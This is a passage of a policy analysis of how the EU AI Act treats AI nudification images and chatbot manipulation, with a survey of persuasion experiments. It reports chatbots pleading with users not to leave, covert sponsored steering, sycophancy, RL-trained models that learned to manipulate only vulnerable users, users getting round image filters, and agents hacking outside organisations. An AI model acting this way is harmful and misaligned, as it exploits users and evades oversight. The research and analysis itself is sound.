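A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Four hypothetical cases show how the two halves work together.

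| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A website uses an app sold for undressing people in photographs | Breach | Breach |
| A furniture shop makes its catalogue with a general image generator that undresses people on request | Breach | No breach |
| A studio gets round the filters of a well-protected generator to make a fake nude of an actress | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A well-protected generator produces such an image by accident | Probably no breach | No breach |

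The shop in the second row commits no offence because its own purpose is lawful, even though its supplier should have built better safeguards.

Private users seem to fall outside the ban. Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If a teenager at home uses an app to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, that is therefore a matter for criminal law. According to Seck and Maier, an EU directive will require every member state from 2027 to criminalise producing such images and then making them accessible to the public.

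American courts are dealing with the same division of responsibility without such a statute. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other plaintiffs were arguing that xAI itself was to blame. Under the European test, a court can hold both parties responsible, the provider for its safeguards and a professional user for his purpose.

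### Adequate safeguards and lawful capability

Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation lists measures a provider could take: removing sexual material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and finished images, detecting abusive accounts and acting on complaints. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably either prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

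Those last words are weaker than the article, which requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output. Seck and Maier had pointed out in March that no safeguard stops every such image and that the drafts didn't explain when safeguards would count as effective. The final text gives authorities a method for deciding this but no numerical threshold. If users try ten million times a year to make forbidden images and the filters stop 99.9% of the attempts, 10,000 images still get through. A court might call that a sufficient reduction, or it might not if a competitor's filters let through only 500.

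Providers also have to anticipate how people will try to get round filters. The limit is again "significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt doesn't count as one, but retraining the model on pornography presumably does. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had argued for a similar limit in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation. They opposed banning systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. They also argued that if another company removes a model's safeguards and builds an app on it, that company should be liable for the app.

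Correction is harder after an open release because the developer cannot see the prompts people enter into downloaded copies of the model or repair those copies. Under the recital, corrective measures therefore have to be reasonable for the way a provider distributes its system, and a provider that keeps control through a website should monitor more. Providers of open models must still take precautions before release. If users can switch off a filter by deleting one line of code, its developer could have trouble arguing that the deletion is a significant modification.

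In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of downloadable models and "gateway" sites, which lead visitors to nudification tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. That figure includes weak connections, such as search results that remained after a site had gone. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on gateway pages, which placed links to AI tools beside a politician's portrait or biography. Someone who only publishes links supplies no AI system, so the ban may not apply to them.

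Under Recital 12, providers may still develop AI's ability to make realistic images of bodies. This ability can also be used for medical illustration, art and virtual fitting rooms. Recital 14 defends the ban as a justified limit on free expression and on the freedom to run a business because it is "closely tailored". The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate precautions. A ban on the ability itself would be much harder to defend as closely tailored.

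The ban is so narrow that it doesn't cover much of what happened on X. Seck and Maier note that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, which would not necessarily fall under the ban. The estimate of three million sexualised images therefore can't be used as an estimate of breaches.

Where Grok did produce nudity, its January version would probably have failed the test. Users needed only a short prompt, they got results on a huge scale, and charging for the tool does not prevent misuse. The later version is harder to judge. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired magazine had found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website and public guides to getting round its restrictions. It is unclear from the images alone when Grok made them. The guides are more relevant, because a provider has to correct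 reported misuse, and anyone could have reported them.

### The first days

When the bans started to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission requested information from Meta, Google's search engine and the app stores of Apple and Google, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked whether nudification apps were available or spreading through their services and what the companies were doing about it. The requests, made under the Digital Services Act, target distributors rather than the apps' makers. This is a practical place to start, since there are only a few large app stores and they are often the main route to the apps.

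The Commission also published draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Providers already have to maintain adequate safeguards, even though the guidelines are not final.

National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and some may not be ready. While the ban was still under negotiation, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that even the authorities already designated had limited powers until their countries passed national laws. Luxembourg's regulators, for example, could not yet enforce the Act at all. Courts have also not yet decided what "adequate" means.

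### Whether the formula could work for manipulation

A manipulation clause copied from this ban would forbid companies to supply a chatbot if they intended it to manipulate people, or if manipulation was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and they had not taken adequate precautions.

Such a clause would help with the pleading chatbot in case B. The present ban requires a deceptive or purposefully manipulative technique, and perhaps nobody at the company asked for the pleas. Under the copied clause, an authority would only have to show that the pleas were predictable and that the company had done too little about them. The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, which repeated scripted goodbyes, could serve almost unchanged as a test of reproducibility. The clause would also create a legal duty to adopt the safeguards that the Commission now recommends in non-binding guidelines.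 Careful companies would benefit from a defence written into the statute.

The image ban also has no harm test. An authority must prove only that the system makes such pictures and lacks safeguards, not that the woman in the picture suffered. Dropping the harm test from the ban on manipulation would remove the requirement that case B is most likely to fail.

The main objection is that manipulation is harder to recognise than an intimate image. An inspector can usually see from an image whether it is realistic, what it exposes and whether the person is identifiable. The only important fact the image doesn't show is whether the person consented. An inspector can learn much less from a chatbot's line such as "I need you, please stay". It may be dialogue in a romance the user is writing with the chatbot, or it may be the fortieth plea to a lonely man who needs to sleep. To tell which, the inspector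 would need to know about the person, the earlier conversation and the effect on him.

A supporter of the formula could reply that an image filter cannot detect consent either. Providers can get around this by refusing all realistic nudes of real people, which blocks some consensual images but leaves nearly every other use of the generator intact. A chatbot that refused all emotional language, however, would be useless for comforting someone, rehearsing a difficult conversation or writing fiction. So the formula depends less on perfect detection than on how much innocent use a provider has to block when detection is imperfect, and preventing manipulation would mean blocking a lot.

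Recital 14 points to a related difficulty. Legislators could leave out a harm test for images because the banned category is narrow. A general ban on manipulation without one could cover advertising, charity appeals and novels, and would be hard to call closely tailored. With the test, authorities would still have to prove significant harm, and the new clause would mainly clarify the duty to take precautions.

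"State of the art" is also a weaker benchmark for manipulation than for images, because image filters are an established technology, while researchers still disagree about how to measure manipulation. If most companion apps plead with users not to leave, a company could defend its own pleas as normal for the industry. In the same audit, the wellness app Flourish responded to goodbyes without manipulation, which suggests that a provider can at least prevent this tactic.

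Copying the rule for deployers would weaken the law. In case C, the retailer wanted larger orders and told its shopping assistant to get them, but it may never have wanted the assistant to lie about stock. A test based only on the deployer's purpose would probably clear the retailer, whereas the present ban on manipulation also covers practices that have the effect of distorting a decision.

The formula looks more promising for particular outputs than for manipulation as a whole. Legislators could require adequate safeguards against false claims of scarcity, or against pleas that follow a user's goodbye. An inspector could recognise either from a transcript and at most one outside fact, such as the seller's actual stock, just as identifying a banned image depends on whether the person consented. Testers could also reproduce these outputs with scripted conversations. But a list of specific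 outputs would miss tactics that legislators had not foreseen. For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking may stop pleading and learn to end each evening's conversation on a cliffhanger instead.

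## Duties on developers of general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for risks such as manipulation. Testing a chatbot before release may reveal manipulative tactics that legislators did not anticipate. These duties regulate the developer's conduct and do not ban any particular output. They apply even before anyone has decided whether the model will be used for sales, transcription or companionship.

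### Which models pose systemic risk

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act divide general-purpose models into two groups. All providers have duties on documentation, copyright and training data, none of which requires a test for manipulation. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products other companies build.

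Capabilities are hard to rank, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would reach that threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A language model counts as general-purpose at a hundredth of that threshold, 10²³, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

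A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. It can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk, and it can change the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that the extra duties would cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

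The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out the extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from the model's development or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

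These duties don't depend on an intended purpose. Under Recital 114, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they apply whether a company offers the model on its own or inside a product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that only builds its model into its own chatbot has still placed the model on the market. Unlike the ban on manipulation, these duties don't require an authority to prove harm, because a missing or careless risk assessment is itself a breach.

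### How the Code of Practice treats manipulation

Article 55 doesn't mention manipulation, but the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers it. Under the code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

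The chapter describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It may involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The chapter emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. It mainly covers manipulation that a model enables, such as a propaganda campaign, but it also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk.

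A signatory starts by writing *risk scenarios*, which are accounts of how the harm could happen. One might describe a political party that uses the model to send each of ten million voters a message built around that voter's fears. Another might describe a finance minister who asks a chatbot for advice every day and receives slanted answers. Under the chapter, the developer decides what number of scenarios and what level of detail are "appropriate".

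The developer then evaluates the model. It can use simulations, experiments with human participants or *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because a model that refuses to write propaganda may write it well once somebody removes the refusals. Under the chapter, they therefore get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

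The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A word such as "moderate" can be enough. It compares the result with its own *risk tiers*. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until better safeguards reduce the risk.

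Whether a model needs extra safeguards can depend on where its developer sets the tiers. Suppose two developers measure how many people change their minds after talking to a model, compared with people who read a campaign leaflet. The first requires extra safeguards once the model is twice as effective as the leaflet, and the second only once it is five times as effective. A model three times as effective would need extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Each company has to justify its tier to the Commission's AI Office, but the chapter gives no figure that would show which is right.

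Developers can also choose their safeguards. The chapter's examples include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests and releasing it in stages, but it requires none of these by name. The safeguards they choose must withstand attempts to get round them.

A developer should normally have given the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so officials can read what the model wrote as well as the developer's summary of it. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

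Incident reports follow fixed deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's mental or physical health | 15 days |

The duty to report applies even if there is only a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm. If a user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the developer might therefore have to report the death once it learns of it, even though the chapter's definition of manipulation concerns large populations.

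### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI still has the same commitments on manipulation as the full signatories, because the other chapters deal with transparency and copyright.

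Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers either.

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has duties under the Act, whose text EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance either. The main difference is that a signatory has promised to assess manipulation, whereas Meta could argue that its models pose no systemic risk of that kind, though it would have to persuade the AI Office.

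### Developers' own frameworks and behaviour rules

Large developers had published risk frameworks before the Code existed, and they disagree about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it did not meet the new criteria. These required a risk to be, among other things, measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

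In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the threshold put its research on manipulation into practice. Its researchers published tests for manipulation in 2026.

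The companies seem to differ mainly on whether manipulation can cause sudden or irreversible disaster. OpenAI reasonably argues that opinions usually change slowly and can change back, but an election cannot easily be rerun. Both frameworks address severe harm on a large scale, so neither was written for cases like a user losing sleep because a chatbot presses him to keep talking.

Because OpenAI signed the Code, it must give the AI Office a measurable risk tier for manipulation, regardless of what its own framework tracks. This limits the effect of its decision in Europe.

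Public rules of model behaviour come closer to protecting individual users. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its model Claude should behave. It allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build on Claude may customise it but may not use it against their own customers, for instance by creating false urgency. The retailer in case C would break that rule if it built its assistant on Claude and told it to invent a shortage. The constitution also asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a caring friend is. The bedtime pleas in case B are hard to reconcile with that standard.

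OpenAI's Model Spec similarly prohibits the assistant from using psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts to steer users towards a hidden agenda. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can limit the topics an assistant discusses but are not allowed to make it manipulate users.

These documents are voluntary conduct rules. They require no proof of harm and cover tactics that nobody has listed. But a company can change its rules at any time, and training may fail to make a model follow them. The Code gives these rules a little more weight, because signatories must tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow and hand over its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. An official can then compare what the model does with what its developer intended.

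### The AI Office's powers and first actions

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own evaluations and order developers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is more than twice as high. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

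The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

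The topics Virkkunen listed did not include manipulation, though the answers about monitoring could provide evidence of it. Security had become urgent because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations during the summer. In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment.

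No comparable action over manipulation appears to have become public by early December 2026. These priorities are understandable, but they also reflect which harms get noticed. A company usually finds out when it has been hacked and has staff who know where to report it, while people manipulated by a chatbot may never realise it.

Staff are also scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion of the AI Office by 38 people, though the two groups may overlap. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. If ten developers each submit assessments of the four compulsory risks, 36 people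 will have forty assessments to check, plus any updates. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and the 2026 amendments promise the Office adequate resources, but only within the limits of the EU's budget procedure.

The Office also supervises most chatbots whose developer built the underlying model. For ChatGPT, it can therefore enforce both OpenAI's duties for the model and the ban on manipulation by the chatbot. The same amendments put the Office in charge of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

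For systems that the Office supervises, the European Union lets it order a company to preserve data, which could matter a great deal in a case like B, where the best evidence is months of private conversations that the company might otherwise delete. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists an investigation, and it can recover the cost of investigating a breach. With both roles in one office, officials could check whether a developer's tests had predicted the behaviour that users later complained about.

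### Individual harm, self-assessment and smaller models

Critics can object that rules about large-scale risk overlook the individual user. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay when he says good night harms one person, not a population. It also needs no exceptional capability to do this, since small companion apps produce such pleas too. A developer could assess the risk of election propaganda flawlessly without ever testing how its chatbot responds when a user tries to end a conversation.

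Individual harms add up when a product has many users. A chatbot with 500 million users that seriously worsened the mental health of one in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people. The Code's safety chapter lists public mental health among the risks that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, and the 15-day deadline for incident reports can apply to a single victim. These provisions allow the AI Office to treat emotional dependence as a systemic risk, but they don't oblige a developer to find that it is one. A developer can also argue that the harm doesn't come from capabilities specific to the most advanced models.

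A second weakness is that developers largely assess their own models. They write the scenarios, choose the tests and set the tiers, and they profit from releasing the model. Some of this is hard to avoid, because developers know their models best and an official test would quickly go out of date. Outside evaluators provide a check. The Code forbids developers from retaliating against evaluators who test released models in good faith, and it normally lets developers delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 working days.

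A developer may release a model without outside evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. That exception could matter for manipulation, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, which is probably the best remedy for self-assessment if the office has enough staff.

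The computing threshold of 10²⁵ calculations leaves out many models that can manipulate users, for example by making them feel guilty. A start-up can also take a large model and train it further to be clingier. Under the Commission's guidelines for model developers, the start-up normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companion apps would come near that. The original developer still has duties, but it may not know what the start-up has done.

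Publishing an open model for download doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, but monitoring downloaded copies is as hard as it is under the image ban. The Code suggests watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. This would reveal a popular tool for writing propaganda more readily than a companion chatbot that someone runs privately on a laptop.

Supporters of the threshold can reply that a two-person company could not afford months of evaluations, and that the Act's bans and consumer law apply to its app however small the underlying model is. This division of labour is reasonable for companion apps, because the company that writes the instructions and profits from longer conversations is often best placed to stop the app from pleading with users to stay. But the apps in which De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells may never have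 to be tested for manipulation before release.

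## Experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

Under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, an authority has to show a prohibited technique, a distorted decision and significant harm. Since 2024, researchers have run several kinds of studies on chatbots, each of which can support a different part of such a case.

| Type of study | What researchers observe | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
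| Scripted test of a chatbot | What the system writes | Technique |
| Randomised experiment | How people's choices differ from those of a comparison group | Distortion |
| Field experiment over several weeks | The same difference in something closer to everyday use | Distortion outside the laboratory |
| Training experiment | What a model learns from a given reward | Where a technique came from |

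None of these studies has measured significant harm.

### Open persuasion

The largest experiments concern chatbots that argue openly for a political position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers followed up on one model and found that between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

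When told to rely on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to provide it, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with human experts across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with the debaters, who had since had extra coaching. Under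 those limits it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, so its advantage probably comes from the volume of information.

The same project also tested whether AI could persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

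These experiments prove influence, but not distortion in the legal sense. Someone who changes their mind after hearing relevant facts has made an informed decision. False claims can prevent an informed decision, but an authority could not rely on the audience to report them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

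### Hidden influence in politics and shopping

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's opinions without telling them it is trying to. They built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions for another eight. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

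Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation. The margin of error for the hidden version runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect on this measure.

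The hidden version had few opportunities to discuss basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. When the subject did come up, the relevant sentences totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

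Hidden instructions can work better when the subject is certain to come up. Earlier in the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a version instructed to present social media favourably, and others got a balanced one. Among 2,922 people, the favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

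A shopping assistant always has a chance to persuade, because the customer has come to buy something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
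|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average across participants.

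Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would by chance. The labels may have had no effect on choices, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. But the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a ten-point reduction, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart, so it doesn't show that labels never work.

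These results complicate laws aimed at hidden techniques. In politics, such a law would restrict the method that had the smallest effect in the field experiment while still allowing open persuasion. There are still reasons to have one. People may object to being secretly steered even when it fails, and a shift of one percentage point among ten million voters would be 100,000 votes. Having to hide its persuasion also seems to limit how forcefully a chatbot can argue, and Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could detect a change in a chatbot by sending it the same questions over time.

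Hidden steering worked well in shopping, and few people noticed it. A law that relies on disclosure could leave most of the effect in place. A ban on false claims would also miss much of it, because the chatbots rarely made things up. They mostly praised the sponsored books and either attached warnings to the others or described them flatly. So a rule against false stock figures would cover the kettle in case C, but not an assistant that describes every cheaper kettle without enthusiasm.

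The book experiment provides fairly strong evidence that chatbots changed participants' choices, but almost no evidence that they caused harm. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of their book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. After participants learned about the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

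### Pleas, flattery and pressure

Scripted tests can show how readily a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models from 2023 and 2024 and used other AI models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of the replies contained a dark pattern. The rate was 77% for user retention, which covers attempts to build a friendship with the user, and 13% for sycophancy, which means flattering users or echoing their views.

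Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. No human users took part, so the test provides no evidence of distortion. The overall rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and models from the same developer tended to score alike. This suggests that developers have some control over the behaviour, which matters for any rule that depends on whether safeguards were feasible.

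In addition to auditing companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative goodbyes keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps. After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot pleaded that it existed solely for them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. The most effective reply was a hook, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

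Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. That comes close to a distorted decision, since people were still typing while trying to go. But the researchers had told everyone when to say goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave. The plea also kept participants for an average of 26 extra seconds, which is not significant harm.

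In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for the plea and 43 for the hook. The hook, the most effective tactic, therefore put people off no more than a neutral reply did. An authority that waits for complaints would probably hear about the pleading chatbot in case B long before it heard about one that uses hooks.

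Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics and their effects in the same experiments, which involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, the rate was 8.8%.

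The model that used more tactics was often no more effective. In the policy conversations, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, possibly because the model resorted to guilt when a participant was already resisting. In a legal case, then, a count of manipulative phrases could support the element of technique, but it would be a poor substitute for evidence of distortion.

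The model also affected investment choices most and health choices least, and results for Indian participants differed from those for British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests a general-purpose model on British voters would therefore learn little about how it influences Indian investors.

Flattery is harder to fit into the legal test, because a flattering chatbot may not be pushing anyone towards a particular choice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. People who received flattering advice became less inclined to act considerately towards others and more inclined to depend on AI. Some of the harm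 could therefore fall on other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology, but the AI Act would count it only if it was significant.

Several days of use may change people in ways that a single conversation does not. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. This is a problem for rules that focus on personalisation. However, every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment does not show how their feelings would have changed without one. The paper also cites Lujain Ibrahim and co-authors, who found that longer exposure to sycophantic advice can reduce people's satisfaction with human company.

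### Manipulation that nobody requested

Developers can produce a manipulative model without intending to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for approval from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings in a chatbot app. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, they learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

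If a company trained a chatbot this way, investigators might find only an instruction to please users, not one to manipulate them. A rule that required proof of the company's intent would then fail. The AI Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" could cause the same problem, although the Commission accepts that the objective may lie in the system itself. A rule based on foreseeable effects would work better. The experiment has been public since November 2024, so a developer that rewards user approval would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. But the users were simulated, so the experiment shows only that this can happen, not how often it happens in commercial products.

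Targeting also makes manipulation easy to miss. Suppose 2% of real users are vulnerable, and an auditor tests a chatbot with 50 realistic user profiles chosen at random. There is a 36% chance that none of the profiles is vulnerable, in which case the chatbot would pass. With 200 profiles, the chance falls to about 2%. Deliberately including vulnerable profiles would work better, but the auditor has to know in advance what makes a user vulnerable.

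Experiments with people also suggest that a chatbot given only a goal can manipulate users without being told how. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes research by Sabour and co-authors in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices, without instructions on which tactics to use. In a two-day, 119-participant pilot for *Tailored to you*, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues noticed this when they read the transcripts, and they changed the model's instructions before the main study. This is mildly encouraging for rules that require testing, since a small trial revealed a problem that nobody had planned.

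### Searching conversations for manipulation

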